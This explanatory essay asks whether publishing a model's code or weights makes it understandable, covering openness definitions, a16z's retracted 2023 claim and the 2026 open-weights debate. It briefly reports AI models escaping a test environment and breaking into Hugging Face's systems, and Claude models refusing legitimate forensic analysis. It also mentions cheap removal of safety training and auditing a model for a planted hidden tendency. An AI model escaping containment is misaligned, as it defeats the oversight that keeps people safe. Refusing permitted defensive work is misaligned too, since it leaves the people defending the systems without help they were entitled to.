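# Do open code and open weights show how an AI model works?

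## What is published when a model's code or weights are released?

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a program that computes its answers from a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training program adjusts these numbers automatically as it works through a large body of text, images or other data, and their final values determine how the model responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the running model. Others put the weights on the internet for anyone to download, sometimes with the code and data used to produce them. People call this "open-source AI" or, more narrowly, "open-weight" AI, and its advocates often say that it makes a model transparent or open to audit.

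People use the word "transparent" for three different things. Disclosure is published information about how a developer built and tested a model. Access is the ability to get at the model's parts, for instance by downloading the weights and running them on one's own machine. Understanding is an account of what the weights compute that is good enough to predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. How much a release adds to each depends first on what it contains.

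### The parts of a model

Engineers write the *training code*. It is an ordinary program, usually in the language Python, and any competent programmer can read it. It defines the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the calculations (how many layers, how wide, how connected), and it contains the rule for adjusting the weights. In its simplest form the rule is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where w is one weight, L measures how wrong the model's latest predictions were, and η is a small step size. The program nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller, then takes the next batch of data and does it again. Engineers choose the rule and the measure of error. The values of w come out of running it.

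The *training data* for a language model are mostly text that people wrote for other reasons, such as web pages, books and computer code, which engineers then collect and filter. A person can read any one document but not all of them, because the training data of large language models run to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), according to the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

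A model's *weights* are the numbers produced by running the training code on the data. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, single this out as a departure from the usual structure of software, because no programmer writes the weights. Anyone can open the weight files and look at the numbers, but it is much harder to see what the numbers do together.

People also write the *inference code*, the program that loads the weights and runs the model. The core of a typical layer is a single line of arithmetic:

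y = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, W is a table of weights, b is a further list of weights, and f is a simple fixed function. Language models add other operations, mainly "attention", in which the calculation for one token uses information from the tokens before it. A programmer can see from the line above that the layer multiplies x by W, but not what values W contains.

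The numbers x and y are *activations*. They exist only while the model runs and differ for every input, so a release does not normally include them. But anyone with the weights and the inference code can record them, or change them partway through a calculation to see what happens. Researchers call this white-box access. A person who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access.

The human-written parts of a model are far smaller than the learned part. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is among the largest models whose weights are public. Its model card (a short descriptive document), *Kimi K3*, summarises the architecture in a table of 21 rows, which an engineer can take in within a few minutes. The model has 93 layers and 896 "experts", which are blocks of weights, and it uses 16 experts for each token. The code that implements the architecture is longer, but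 a few thousand lines are enough to define a large language model's architecture, and a person can read those in a few days.

Moonshot AI posted the 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. They fill 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). A person who looked at each weight for one second, without sleeping, would need about 89,000 years to see them all. Only 104 billion of the weights take part in processing any one token, but looking at those alone would take about 3,300 years. The next largest open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model*, and would take about 51,000 years.

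K3 also produces many activations. It represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers and passes that list through 93 layers. Even if we count only one list per layer, a single token produces about 667,000 activations, and the model accepts inputs of up to a million tokens.

### Kinds of release

Three release arrangements are common. With API-only access, the developer offers just a programming interface (API), through which users send text to the developer's servers and get text back. An open-weight release provides the trained weights and usually the code to run them. A fully open release adds the training code and data, and usually intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, makes a similar comparison between open-weight and fully open releases.

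| Can an outsider get... | Programming interface only | Open weights | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| the training code? | no | usually not | yes |
| the training data? | no | no | yes |
| the final weights? | no | yes | yes |
| intermediate checkpoints? | no | usually not | usually |
| the inference code? | no | usually | yes |
| activations, by running the model? | no | yes | yes |

Many releases don't fit neatly into any of these columns. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of publishing inference code but keeping the weights closed. A developer can also give the weights only to vetted researchers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) coined the term "differential openness" to describe how each component of an AI system, from computing power to labour, has its own spectrum of openness, and how a change that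 serves one policy goal may undermine another.

"Open code" on its own can mean very little. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI*, recounts that when Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023, the source code it made available was the inference code. A reader of that code could see how to run LLaMA, but would have needed the training code and the data to see how Meta had trained it.

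### Competing definitions of "open"

In October 2024 the board of the Open Source Initiative approved a definition of open-source AI. The text, which the Open Source Initiative publishes as version 1.0, starts from the freedoms that open-source software has long guaranteed: to use a system for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. For a machine-learning system, a developer has to provide three things to secure those freedoms:

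- the parameters, under terms the Initiative approves;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system;
- "data information", meaning a description of the training data detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item, which covers training data, was the most disputed. A developer may withhold data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records, as long as it describes the data fully. A year later, FOSS Force (2025) listed the lack of a requirement for open training data first among the main criticisms. The Open Source Initiative replies that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to the few systems that developers can train on open data alone.

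In the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's director, describes the Open Source AI Definition as a threshold that a system either meets or misses, and rejects the idea of a spectrum. Volunteers tested the definition on existing models while the Initiative was drafting it. According to the Initiative's question-and-answer page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible licences, or both. The Initiative adds that these results are not certifications. The models that failed were the better-known ones, and people routinely called several of them open source.

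The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, has backed a graded scheme. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate two properties that the word "open" usually blends. Completeness is how many of a model's components the developer releases. Openness is whether each of those components carries a licence free of restrictions. They then list 17 components and sort releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below:

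- Class III, "Open Model": the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation, including test results.
- Class II, "Open Tooling": also the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- Class I, "Open Science": also the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and intermediate checkpoints.

White and colleagues also point out that a model's architecture is code while its parameters are data, so the software licences that developers usually attach to weights do not suit them well. The Linux Foundation (2026) has since released OpenMDW-1.1, a licence designed for AI model distributions.

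The two schemes disagree about a very common kind of release, in which the developer publishes the weights under an unrestricted licence, with the architecture code and decent documentation, but keeps the training code and data private. White and colleagues would call this an Open Model, but it doesn't meet the Initiative's definition of open source. Both schemes rule out restrictive licences such as Kimi K3's. Willison reports that this licence requires any company that sells access to hosted models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI once the company's revenue passes 20 million dollars over twelve months. Under White and colleagues' rules, a release with such a restriction doesn't qualify for even the lowest class.

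People still use these terms inconsistently. Willison gave Moonshot AI credit for writing "open weight" rather than "open source", but Moonshot AI uses both on its product page, and the financial news service Yicai reported the release as the first "open-source" model of its size (Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). In May 2026 G7 ministers adopted a shared vocabulary, which the Open Source Initiative (2026) helped to draft. It reserves "open weights" for models under an open-source licence and labels those under proprietary terms "weights available". K3 seems to belong in the second group. The G7 text also describes openness as a spectrum, a view Maffulli had argued against the year before.

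Both definitions list only things a developer can release as files, and this matters more to the question of how a model works than their differences do. White and colleagues' 17 components consist of code, data, weights and documents, and the Initiative's list is the same in kind. The Initiative's freedom to "study how the system works" is a right to examine these parts, and nobody has to show that examining them leads to an understanding of the system.

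### Disclosure, access and understanding

Developers of closed models normally publish information about them without releasing the weights. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it published a long technical report of test results and risk assessments but withheld the weights. The NTIA notes that developers of closed models can increase transparency through documentation, such as model cards and data sheets. Readers of these documents learn what the developer chose to report, but they cannot check it against the model's internals.

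Mistral's release of Mixtral 8x7B later in 2023 was nearly the opposite case. The company first distributed the weights through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. Anyone with the link could download the complete model, run it and alter it. The files did not describe the training data, and having them was not enough to know what the weights computed.

People can also understand a model without public access to its code or weights, though the example has to come from a much simpler kind of model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses the American credit-scoring company FICO, which trains its models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. A logistic regression multiplies each fact about a borrower (debt ratio, number of late payments and so on) by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.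 FICO does not publish its formula, but its staff can state what each weight does to a score. Even borrowers partly understand it, and Lipton notes that they can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same as before. Some of their understanding may come from advice FICO publishes on raising scores, but they can make such predictions without having the weights.

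Lipton also breaks "understanding how a model works" into separate tests. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a medical decision tree, for example, one branch might represent all patients whose blood pressure is above a certain level.

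Kimi K3 fails the simulation test because it requires too many calculations. Each of the 104 billion weights in use requires roughly one multiplication per token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need the same 3,300 years to produce one token of an answer. Lipton acknowledges that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. If an hour is reasonable, one K3 token would take a person about 29 million times too long.

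A very large model can still be decomposable, meaning that each of its parts makes sense. But Lipton warns that even the weights of small models can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency, so someone who read that weight alone could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines. People who download a model's published weights therefore still have to work out what they mean.

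In *How the machine 'thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) identifies three sources of opacity in algorithms, such as those used for spam filtering and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between machine learning's mathematical optimisation over a great many variables at once and the way people reason and attach meaning to things.

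Publication removes the secrecy only for the parts that the developer publishes. It does not teach anyone to read code, but skilled readers can then examine those parts on everyone else's behalf, which is a real benefit. It leaves the mismatch unchanged, even for experts. The Open Source Initiative acknowledges this in its answers to common questions, where it describes the behaviour of large language models as "often unpredictable and inexplicable" and makes no exception for the models that passed its test.

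## Who has said that openness makes AI models transparent?

The Open Source Initiative accepts that a model can meet its definition and still behave inexplicably. Some supporters of open AI have told governments otherwise. The best-documented case is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture capital firm. In late 2023 it told the US president that the AI industry had solved the problem of explaining what its models do, and that this made open models trustworthy. It then repeated the claim to a House of Lords committee and at a US Senate forum. In July 2026 the firm signed a joint letter defending open weights, which made a much more modest case.

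### The letter to President Biden

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that included a plan for the government to develop guidelines for testing and approving models. According to the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, objected that reporting to the government would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, and that the order could affect the open-source community. The firm explained its concerns in a letter to Biden, which it posted on the social network X on 3 November.

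The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed and recruited about fifteen others. These included Yann LeCun, who headed AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen, and John Carmack, a programmer whose start-up aims to build artificial general intelligence. The Press Herald also names the heads of three technology companies: Amjad Masad of Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify.

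One sentence in the letter dealt with the "black box" problem, that people can see what goes into an AI model and what comes out but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The signatories acknowledged that advocates of AI safety guidelines often raise this problem, but wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models". They did not specify which advancements.

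### The same claim in London and at the Senate

After writing to Biden, Andreessen Horowitz used the same sentence in written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had opened an inquiry into large language models on 7 July 2023 (UK Parliament, *Large language models*, 2023). The firm probably sent the evidence no later than the first days of 2024, because a copy on another website is dated 8 January.

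Much of Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* is adapted from American material. Several passages match Casado's statement to the Senate forum almost word for word, except that the UK replaces the United States as a "technological beacon". The evidence given to British peers still includes the claim that it is no hyperbole to call America's AI leadership crucial.

The Senate forum on 6 December 2023 was the eighth in a series that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, hosted with three other senators. Its subject was how to guard against "doomsday scenarios". The other participants included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) complained that people who make such warnings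 offer little or no data, and asked for policy based on facts rather than speculation.

Casado then repeated the sentence from the letter with slight changes. Casado wrote that proponents of safety guidelines say the reasoning behind a model's conclusions is not "explainable", but that recent advances by the industry "have now solved this problem". The statement contains no data on this point either, and cites no research.

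In a paragraph about security, Casado compares open source to peer review, with thousands or even millions of people checking each line of code for flaws, and concludes that this scrutiny makes heavy regulation unnecessary. Later in the same statement, Casado writes that open-source AI guarantees that the models Americans use will "remain transparent, accountable, and adaptable".

### Objections and retractions

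*Links For February 2024* (2024), a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read by people who work on AI, ridiculed the firm's evidence to the Lords. It acknowledged some promising first steps towards explaining models, but concluded that no AI researcher would support the firm's claim, and that the firm either did not know the basics of a field it was investing in or was committing perjury.

The fullest account of the affair is *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, so they oppose Andreessen Horowitz in the wider argument over regulation. Their account doesn't depend much on their own judgement, though, because they quote other people, including one of the letter's signatories.

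They quote Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to work out piece by piece what a model's internal calculations do. Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known that the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say that people don't understand how neural networks work. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all made similar admissions in 2024 or 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in an essay on interpretability, which lists difficulty in judging whether an AI system is sentient as one consequence of opacity.

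Some people in AI safety partly blame interpretability researchers, whose announcements can make a partial result sound like a general one. Others reply that those researchers had said clearly that the problem was far from solved, and that only the firm was at fault. The second view seems fairer. An investor might well overrate a promising paper, but the firm told two governments that the whole problem had been solved.

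By June 2024 both Casado and Carmack had backed down. Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue", according to If Anyone Builds It. Many people support open-source AI for other reasons, such as competition or cheaper research, which don't depend on the statement being true.

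Nobody seems to have corrected the official record. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know of the firm or any of the signatories contacting the US or UK government to correct it. In August 2026 the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* still listed Casado's 2023 statement that the industry had solved the black-box problem, and the document itself has no correction attached.

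### What the sentence would have needed

Casado and Carmack took back the claim that people can explain how AI models reach their conclusions. The firm had also inferred from that claim that open-source models have "integrity", but this would not follow even if the claim were true.

If researchers had a method that could explain any model, the developer of a closed model could use it too. With an open model, outsiders could also apply the method themselves, but someone would still have to do so, and they might find problems. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, an accurate explanation of why it does so doesn't make the advice any safer, and someone still has to fix the model.

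The firm also did not define "integrity". In computer security, the word usually means that nobody has tampered with a file. Anyone can check this for a set of weights, without understanding the model, by computing a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) and comparing it with the one the developer published. If the firm meant instead that open models are free of hidden flaws, it needed evidence that people find such flaws by examining the models, but it offered none.

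The phrase "open-source code models" adds to the confusion. The volunteers Casado describes read lines of code, but what a model has learned is in its weights, which contain no code. A critic could therefore accept everything Casado wrote about peer review of software and still ask how it applies to AI models. The sentence about the black box was Casado's answer to that objection. Without that sentence, the comparison with peer review and Casado's argument that scrutiny makes regulation unnecessary cover only the small part of a model that people wrote.

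### More cautious versions

Other advocates of openness avoided the mistake at the time. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from the same autumn as the letter to Biden, called for a range of approaches from open source to open science. The signatories wanted these to speed up the understanding of AI's risks by enabling independent research, and to increase public scrutiny by helping regulators adopt monitoring tools. They said openness could help researchers reach this understanding, and did not claim that anyone already had it.

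Andreessen Horowitz later toned down its language. In its recommendations for a US national AI action plan, the firm credits open-source models with lowering barriers to entry and "providing transparency", but doesn't say what the transparency consists of.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model is open source, so developers can analyse the code and remove harmful side effects. He was answering Senator Jacky Rosen, who had asked how the United States should approach AI models from adversarial countries such as China. Smith also said that Microsoft bars its employees from using DeepSeek's app because of worries about data security and propaganda. This account comes from a summary by Tiber Creek Group (2025), a Washington lobbying firm, and Smith's exact words may have been more careful.

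Smith's distinction between the app and the model makes sense for data security, because a company that runs the model on its own machines does not have to send its data to DeepSeek. The distinction works less well for propaganda, because a political slant in a model's answers comes from the weights, and a developer would not find it by analysing the code. Developers can try to remove a slant by training the model further and then testing its answers. Open weights make this possible, but the process is trial and error, and developers do not have to know how the model produced the slant.

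### The letter of July 2026

The argument over open weights intensified again in July 2026, after Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. The Chinese model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning some Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The labs were accused of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a White House official had said Moonshot AI distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5.

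A group of American technology companies and their allies responded with an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", dated 24 July, three days before Moonshot AI posted K3's weights. Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, promoted it by claiming that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

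The list of signatories grew about tenfold in a few weeks, while the text stayed the same. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Andreessen Horowitz also signed, as did Replit and Mistral, whose chief executives had signed the letter to Biden. Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models, joined over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. A version from later that month, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270, including Amazon and Goodfire, an interpretability company, but not Anthropic.

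Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights create competition, free customers from dependence on a single supplier, and let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of weights once they release them and modified versions are hard to trace.

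The letter makes fairly modest claims about transparency. It defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run". It says that many different researchers and developers can take such models and "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards" and make gradual improvements. It does not use the words "understand" or "explain", or mention a black-box problem.

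A model's "behavior" is what it does in response to inputs, and researchers can study that in a closed model too, by sending it questions. Having the weights makes this easier, partly because the developer cannot swap the model for a new version halfway through a study or cut off a researcher whose results are embarrassing. But a researcher can catalogue a model's behaviour at length without learning what produces it. "Inspect" is vaguer. It could mean anything from opening the files to fully analysing the calculations, and the signatories don't say which they mean.

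In a few places the signatories suggest more than this. They warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", which suggests that outsiders can detect the failures of open ones. They write that open models "increase transparency", but don't say what becomes visible. They begin and end their argument with open-source software, which they credit with showing that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. In software, transparency meant that programmers could read the source code. A reader who assumes it means the same for weights will conclude something close to the 2023 claim, although the signatories never make it.

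Their strongest statements about safety are also hedged. They say openness "may" be one of the most important paths to safety, and that safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. This was a considerable retreat from Andreessen Horowitz's earlier claim to a president that the matter was settled.

### The Brookings commentary

*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, a commentary published by Brookings on 10 August 2026, makes a somewhat stronger claim. It says that open systems can be the foundation for more secure ones because they are "open to scrutiny by anyone and easier to evaluate", while only people inside the companies that developed closed models examine those models' inner workings. Brookings, a Washington think tank, attributes such commentaries to their authors and takes no position itself.

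That contrast makes sense only if outsiders can learn something useful by examining the inner workings of open models. Outsiders do have access to those workings, but the commentary gives no example of anyone who found a flaw by examining them.

Its main example is about using an open-weight model to investigate a break-in, not about seeing how the model works. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safety guardrails didn't distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The staff then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help work out how the intrusion had happened.

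This is good evidence that defenders can need a model whose developer cannot restrict what they do with it, but it has no bearing on whether GLM-5.2 is transparent. As far as the commentary shows, Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2 as a tool and did not need to look inside it.

### Amodei's reply

Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, responded to Anthropic's absence from the letter by accusing the company of using safety concerns to protect its business. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", valuable to businesses, developers and researchers.

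Amodei agreed with much of the letter:

- Open weights let more people and businesses take part in the AI economy.
- They make for more competition, "at least for some use cases".
- They give customers greater control.
- Governments should deal with distillation through targeted legal and commercial measures.

Amodei disagreed about safety, and disputed in the reply that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Developers also find it very hard to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw the weights after release.

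The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The signatories wrote that open models "allow" people to develop safeguards, which could be true even if the work is harder overall. They were less guarded about defence, saying that open models "broaden defensive capability". Attackers could still gain more from the same models than defenders do, and the letter gives no evidence about which side gains more. Amodei did not claim to have any either, and wanted rigorous testing before release to answer such questions.

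Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei conceded that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would shield US AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been the goal. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, computing power or services to people who run open models.

Amodei did not comment on the claims that open weights let outsiders examine a model's behaviour or that they increase transparency, but one proposal in the reply is relevant to both. Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) If publishing the weights were enough to show whether a model was safe, open models would not need these tests. The signatories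 do not claim that it is enough either, since they present open weights as a way to get more testing done.

### A strong, a middle and a weak claim

People who call open models transparent may be making any of three claims, which differ a great deal in how much they promise.

| Claim | What publishing the code or weights would do | Who has come close to making it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | give people an understanding of what the model computes | Andreessen Horowitz and Casado in 2023 |
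| Middle | make the model auditable, so that skilled outsiders can find serious flaws, including ones the developer missed or hid | Brookings; Smith, by Tiber Creek Group's summary |
| Weak | let more people test the model | the signatories of the July 2026 letter |

In its version of the strong claim, Andreessen Horowitz credited the understanding to recent advances in research, not to publication alone. But its conclusion was about open models in particular, and Casado told senators that open source would keep models transparent. To establish the strong claim, someone would have to work out from the published files what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

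The middle claim requires less of the auditor, who has to find the flaws that matter but doesn't have to be able to explain the rest of the model. Researchers can test this claim by training a model to have a secret tendency, giving the weights to auditors who don't know what the tendency is, and seeing whether they discover it more often than auditors who can only ask the model questions.

The weak claim is almost true by definition, because once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and test it without asking permission. It is still unclear how many people do so, and how much they find that the developer's tests would have missed.

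Anyone who accepts the strong claim should accept the other two, because a person who understood a model could also audit and test it. But evidence for a weaker claim doesn't support a stronger one. If a thousand research teams tested an open model and published their findings, that would support the weak claim, but every one of them might still be unable to explain why the model answers as it does. Refuting the strong claim doesn't refute the middle one either. An auditor might find a hidden tendency in a model that nobody can explain as a whole, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain produces thought.

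## Why does reading the code work for ordinary software but not for a trained model?

Programmers can learn a lot about an ordinary program from its source code because people wrote each line to make a computer do something specific. Supporters of open AI often cite this history, as the signatories of the July 2026 letter did. But like Casado's comparison with peer review, the argument applies only to the parts of a model that people wrote, not to the learned weights.

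### How open source earned its reputation

Source code is the form of a program that people write and edit. Anyone who knows the language can read a line such as "if age < 18, refuse sale" and predict that a shop's program will refuse any customer under 18, including customers it has never handled. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software helps keep code readable in this way. It requires developers to publish the code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, and forbids them from deliberately scrambling it.

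In the 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond argued that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look at a program, every fault will be obvious to somebody. The history of software only partly supports this "many eyes" argument.

OpenSSL is a free program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. From 2012 it had a feature that let a visitor's computer send the server a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection was still alive. The visitor's computer also sent the message's length, which OpenSSL didn't check. An attacker could send a single byte, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. This fault, known as Heartbleed, was in public code for about two years before a Google engineer and a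 Finnish security company independently found it in 2014. Few people had looked at the code, and OpenSSL had only one full-time developer.

Once somebody looked, though, reading the code worked very well. The fault was in a few lines. The repair added a check that the claimed length matched the data that had arrived, and any competent programmer could see why that was enough. Website operators around the world could then install it.

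A second case, from 2024, was deliberate sabotage. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the maintainers of xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, and then added a backdoor to it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, caught it after noticing that remote logins took half a second too long. Jia Tan had put most of the malicious code in binary files disguised as test data, which reviewers have little reason to open and could not easily read if they did. A model's weights are more like those files than like OpenSSL's source code, because reviewers can't easily read them either.

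### The same steps with a trained model

Suppose a hospital finds that its dosing software recommends too much of a drug for small children. If people wrote the software by hand, a programmer can search the code for the drug's name, find the formula, and see that it leaves out the patient's weight. The programmer adds the missing term, a colleague checks the change, and other hospitals can copy the fix.

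Now suppose the hospital uses an open-weight chatbot that makes the same mistake. The inference code contains nothing about the drug. It multiplies and adds the same tables of weights whether the user asks about a dose or a poem, and the tables are labeled by their position in the network, not by subject. The programmer can still train the model further on correct answers and test it again, but this may change billions of weights at once, including some that affect other answers. A colleague can read a two-line code repair and see what it leaves unchanged, but has to rely mostly on tests to check a new set of weights.

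In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) find the same weakness in the analogy. People who discover a security bug in open-source software can often get quite far in working out its cause. For open-weight models, the paper gives the example of a chatbot that overuses the word "delve". The habit might come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but people without the data can only make an educated guess.

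Nobel and colleagues accept part of the "many eyes" argument. Outsiders can attack a model to find its weaknesses, check its answers for prejudice and publish what they learn, all without knowing how the developer made the model.

Reading still works for the code around the weights. In March 2024 Daniel Han, of the start-up Unsloth, found several bugs in public code for running Google's Gemma model, including small arithmetic errors that made its answers worse. Han could find and fix these by reading the code, as with any other program, because people had written the faulty lines.

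### Are weights source code, a compiled program or neither?

Before a computer runs source code, a compiler usually translates it into machine instructions, and software companies often sell only the result, known as a binary. In the 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, compared a neural network's training data and architecture to source code, training to compiling, and the finished network to the binary. By this comparison, a company that releases only a model's weights would be giving away a binary without its source code.

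One can also argue that weights are source code, if source code means the form that people prefer to modify. Even developers who have all the training data commonly start from existing weights to change a model. Weights are also much easier to alter usefully than a binary. Nobel and colleagues note that someone can remove an open model's safety training for less than 200 dollars.

| | Source code | Compiled program | Weights |
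|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read it? | yes | slowly, with special tools | the numbers, but mostly not what they do together |
| Can a person modify it? | yes, line by line | small repairs, with difficulty | yes, by further training, then testing for side effects |
| Can a person rebuild the program from scratch with it? | yes | no | no, without the training code and data |

A trained model is harder to rebuild than ordinary software with published source code, and in this respect it is more like a compiled program. Nobel and colleagues compare a model to a cake, because nobody can take a cake apart to recover the exact ingredients and how the baker combined them. They also point out that Apple could build its Darwin operating system on older open-source projects because it had their source code, and that nobody outside Meta could do the same with Llama 2.

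However, weights differ from both source code and binaries in what a reader can learn from them. A binary is explained by the source code that programmers wrote. If that code is lost, specialists can often reconstruct much of the logic, because people designed it and the compiler preserved it. No one wrote such an explanation for a model. Someone with all the training data and code for Kimi K3 would know what went into it and, with enough computing power, could train a similar model, but would still have no description of what either model computes. Weights therefore seem best described as neither source code nor a binary. For the same reason, a fully open release, which would satisfy Karpathy's comparison, does not give readers what they get from the source code of ordinary software.

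The Open Source Initiative avoids the choice by treating the three things its AI definition requires as together forming the preferred form for modifying a system. That rule is sensible for changing a model, but it doesn't address reading one.

### The argument over government algorithms

Politicians and scholars were arguing about published code before there were chatbots. In August 2017, James Vacca, a New York City Council member, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of any algorithm they used to target services, impose penalties or police people. The agencies would also have had to let the public submit their own data and see the results.

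The proposal was reasonable for some of the software in use. In 2016 Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, read the source code of a DNA-matching program that the city's medical examiner had developed. According to ProPublica, he found that it dropped data from its calculations in ways its users might not notice. People had written the program's rules by hand, so a reader could find the fault. Vacca's second requirement would probably have been more useful for a system that had learned its rules from data, because people can test such a system without being able to read it.

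Critics worried about vendors' trade secrets and about people using the code to cheat the systems. The council removed both requirements, and the law it passed that December only set up a task force to make recommendations. Some task force members later complained that the city would not tell them enough about the systems they were supposed to study.

*Accountable Algorithms*, by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, makes the best-known legal case against relying on source code. It argues that disclosing the code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision was fair. Disclosure is insufficient partly because a reader cannot tell whether the published code is the code an agency ran, or what data it ran on. Even experts can misread long programs, and computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine how every program will behave. Machine learning makes matters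 worse, because the code that learns a decision rule from data does not contain the rule.

Their argument that disclosure is unnecessary relies on cryptography. An agency first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters computed from its decision rule. The string does not reveal the rule, but the agency cannot change the rule later without somebody noticing. After deciding a case, the agency supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule, applied to that person's data, gives that result. A taxpayer could then check that the tax office chose whom to audit by the rule it had fixed in advance, without learning how to avoid an audit.

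These proofs address a different problem from opacity. An agency could apply an unfair rule consistently and prove that it had done so. Kroll and his co-authors therefore also want designers to decide beforehand what fairness requires and build in ways to demonstrate it. For a learned model, a proof could establish which weights an agency used, but people would still need another way to find out whether those weights produce unfair decisions.

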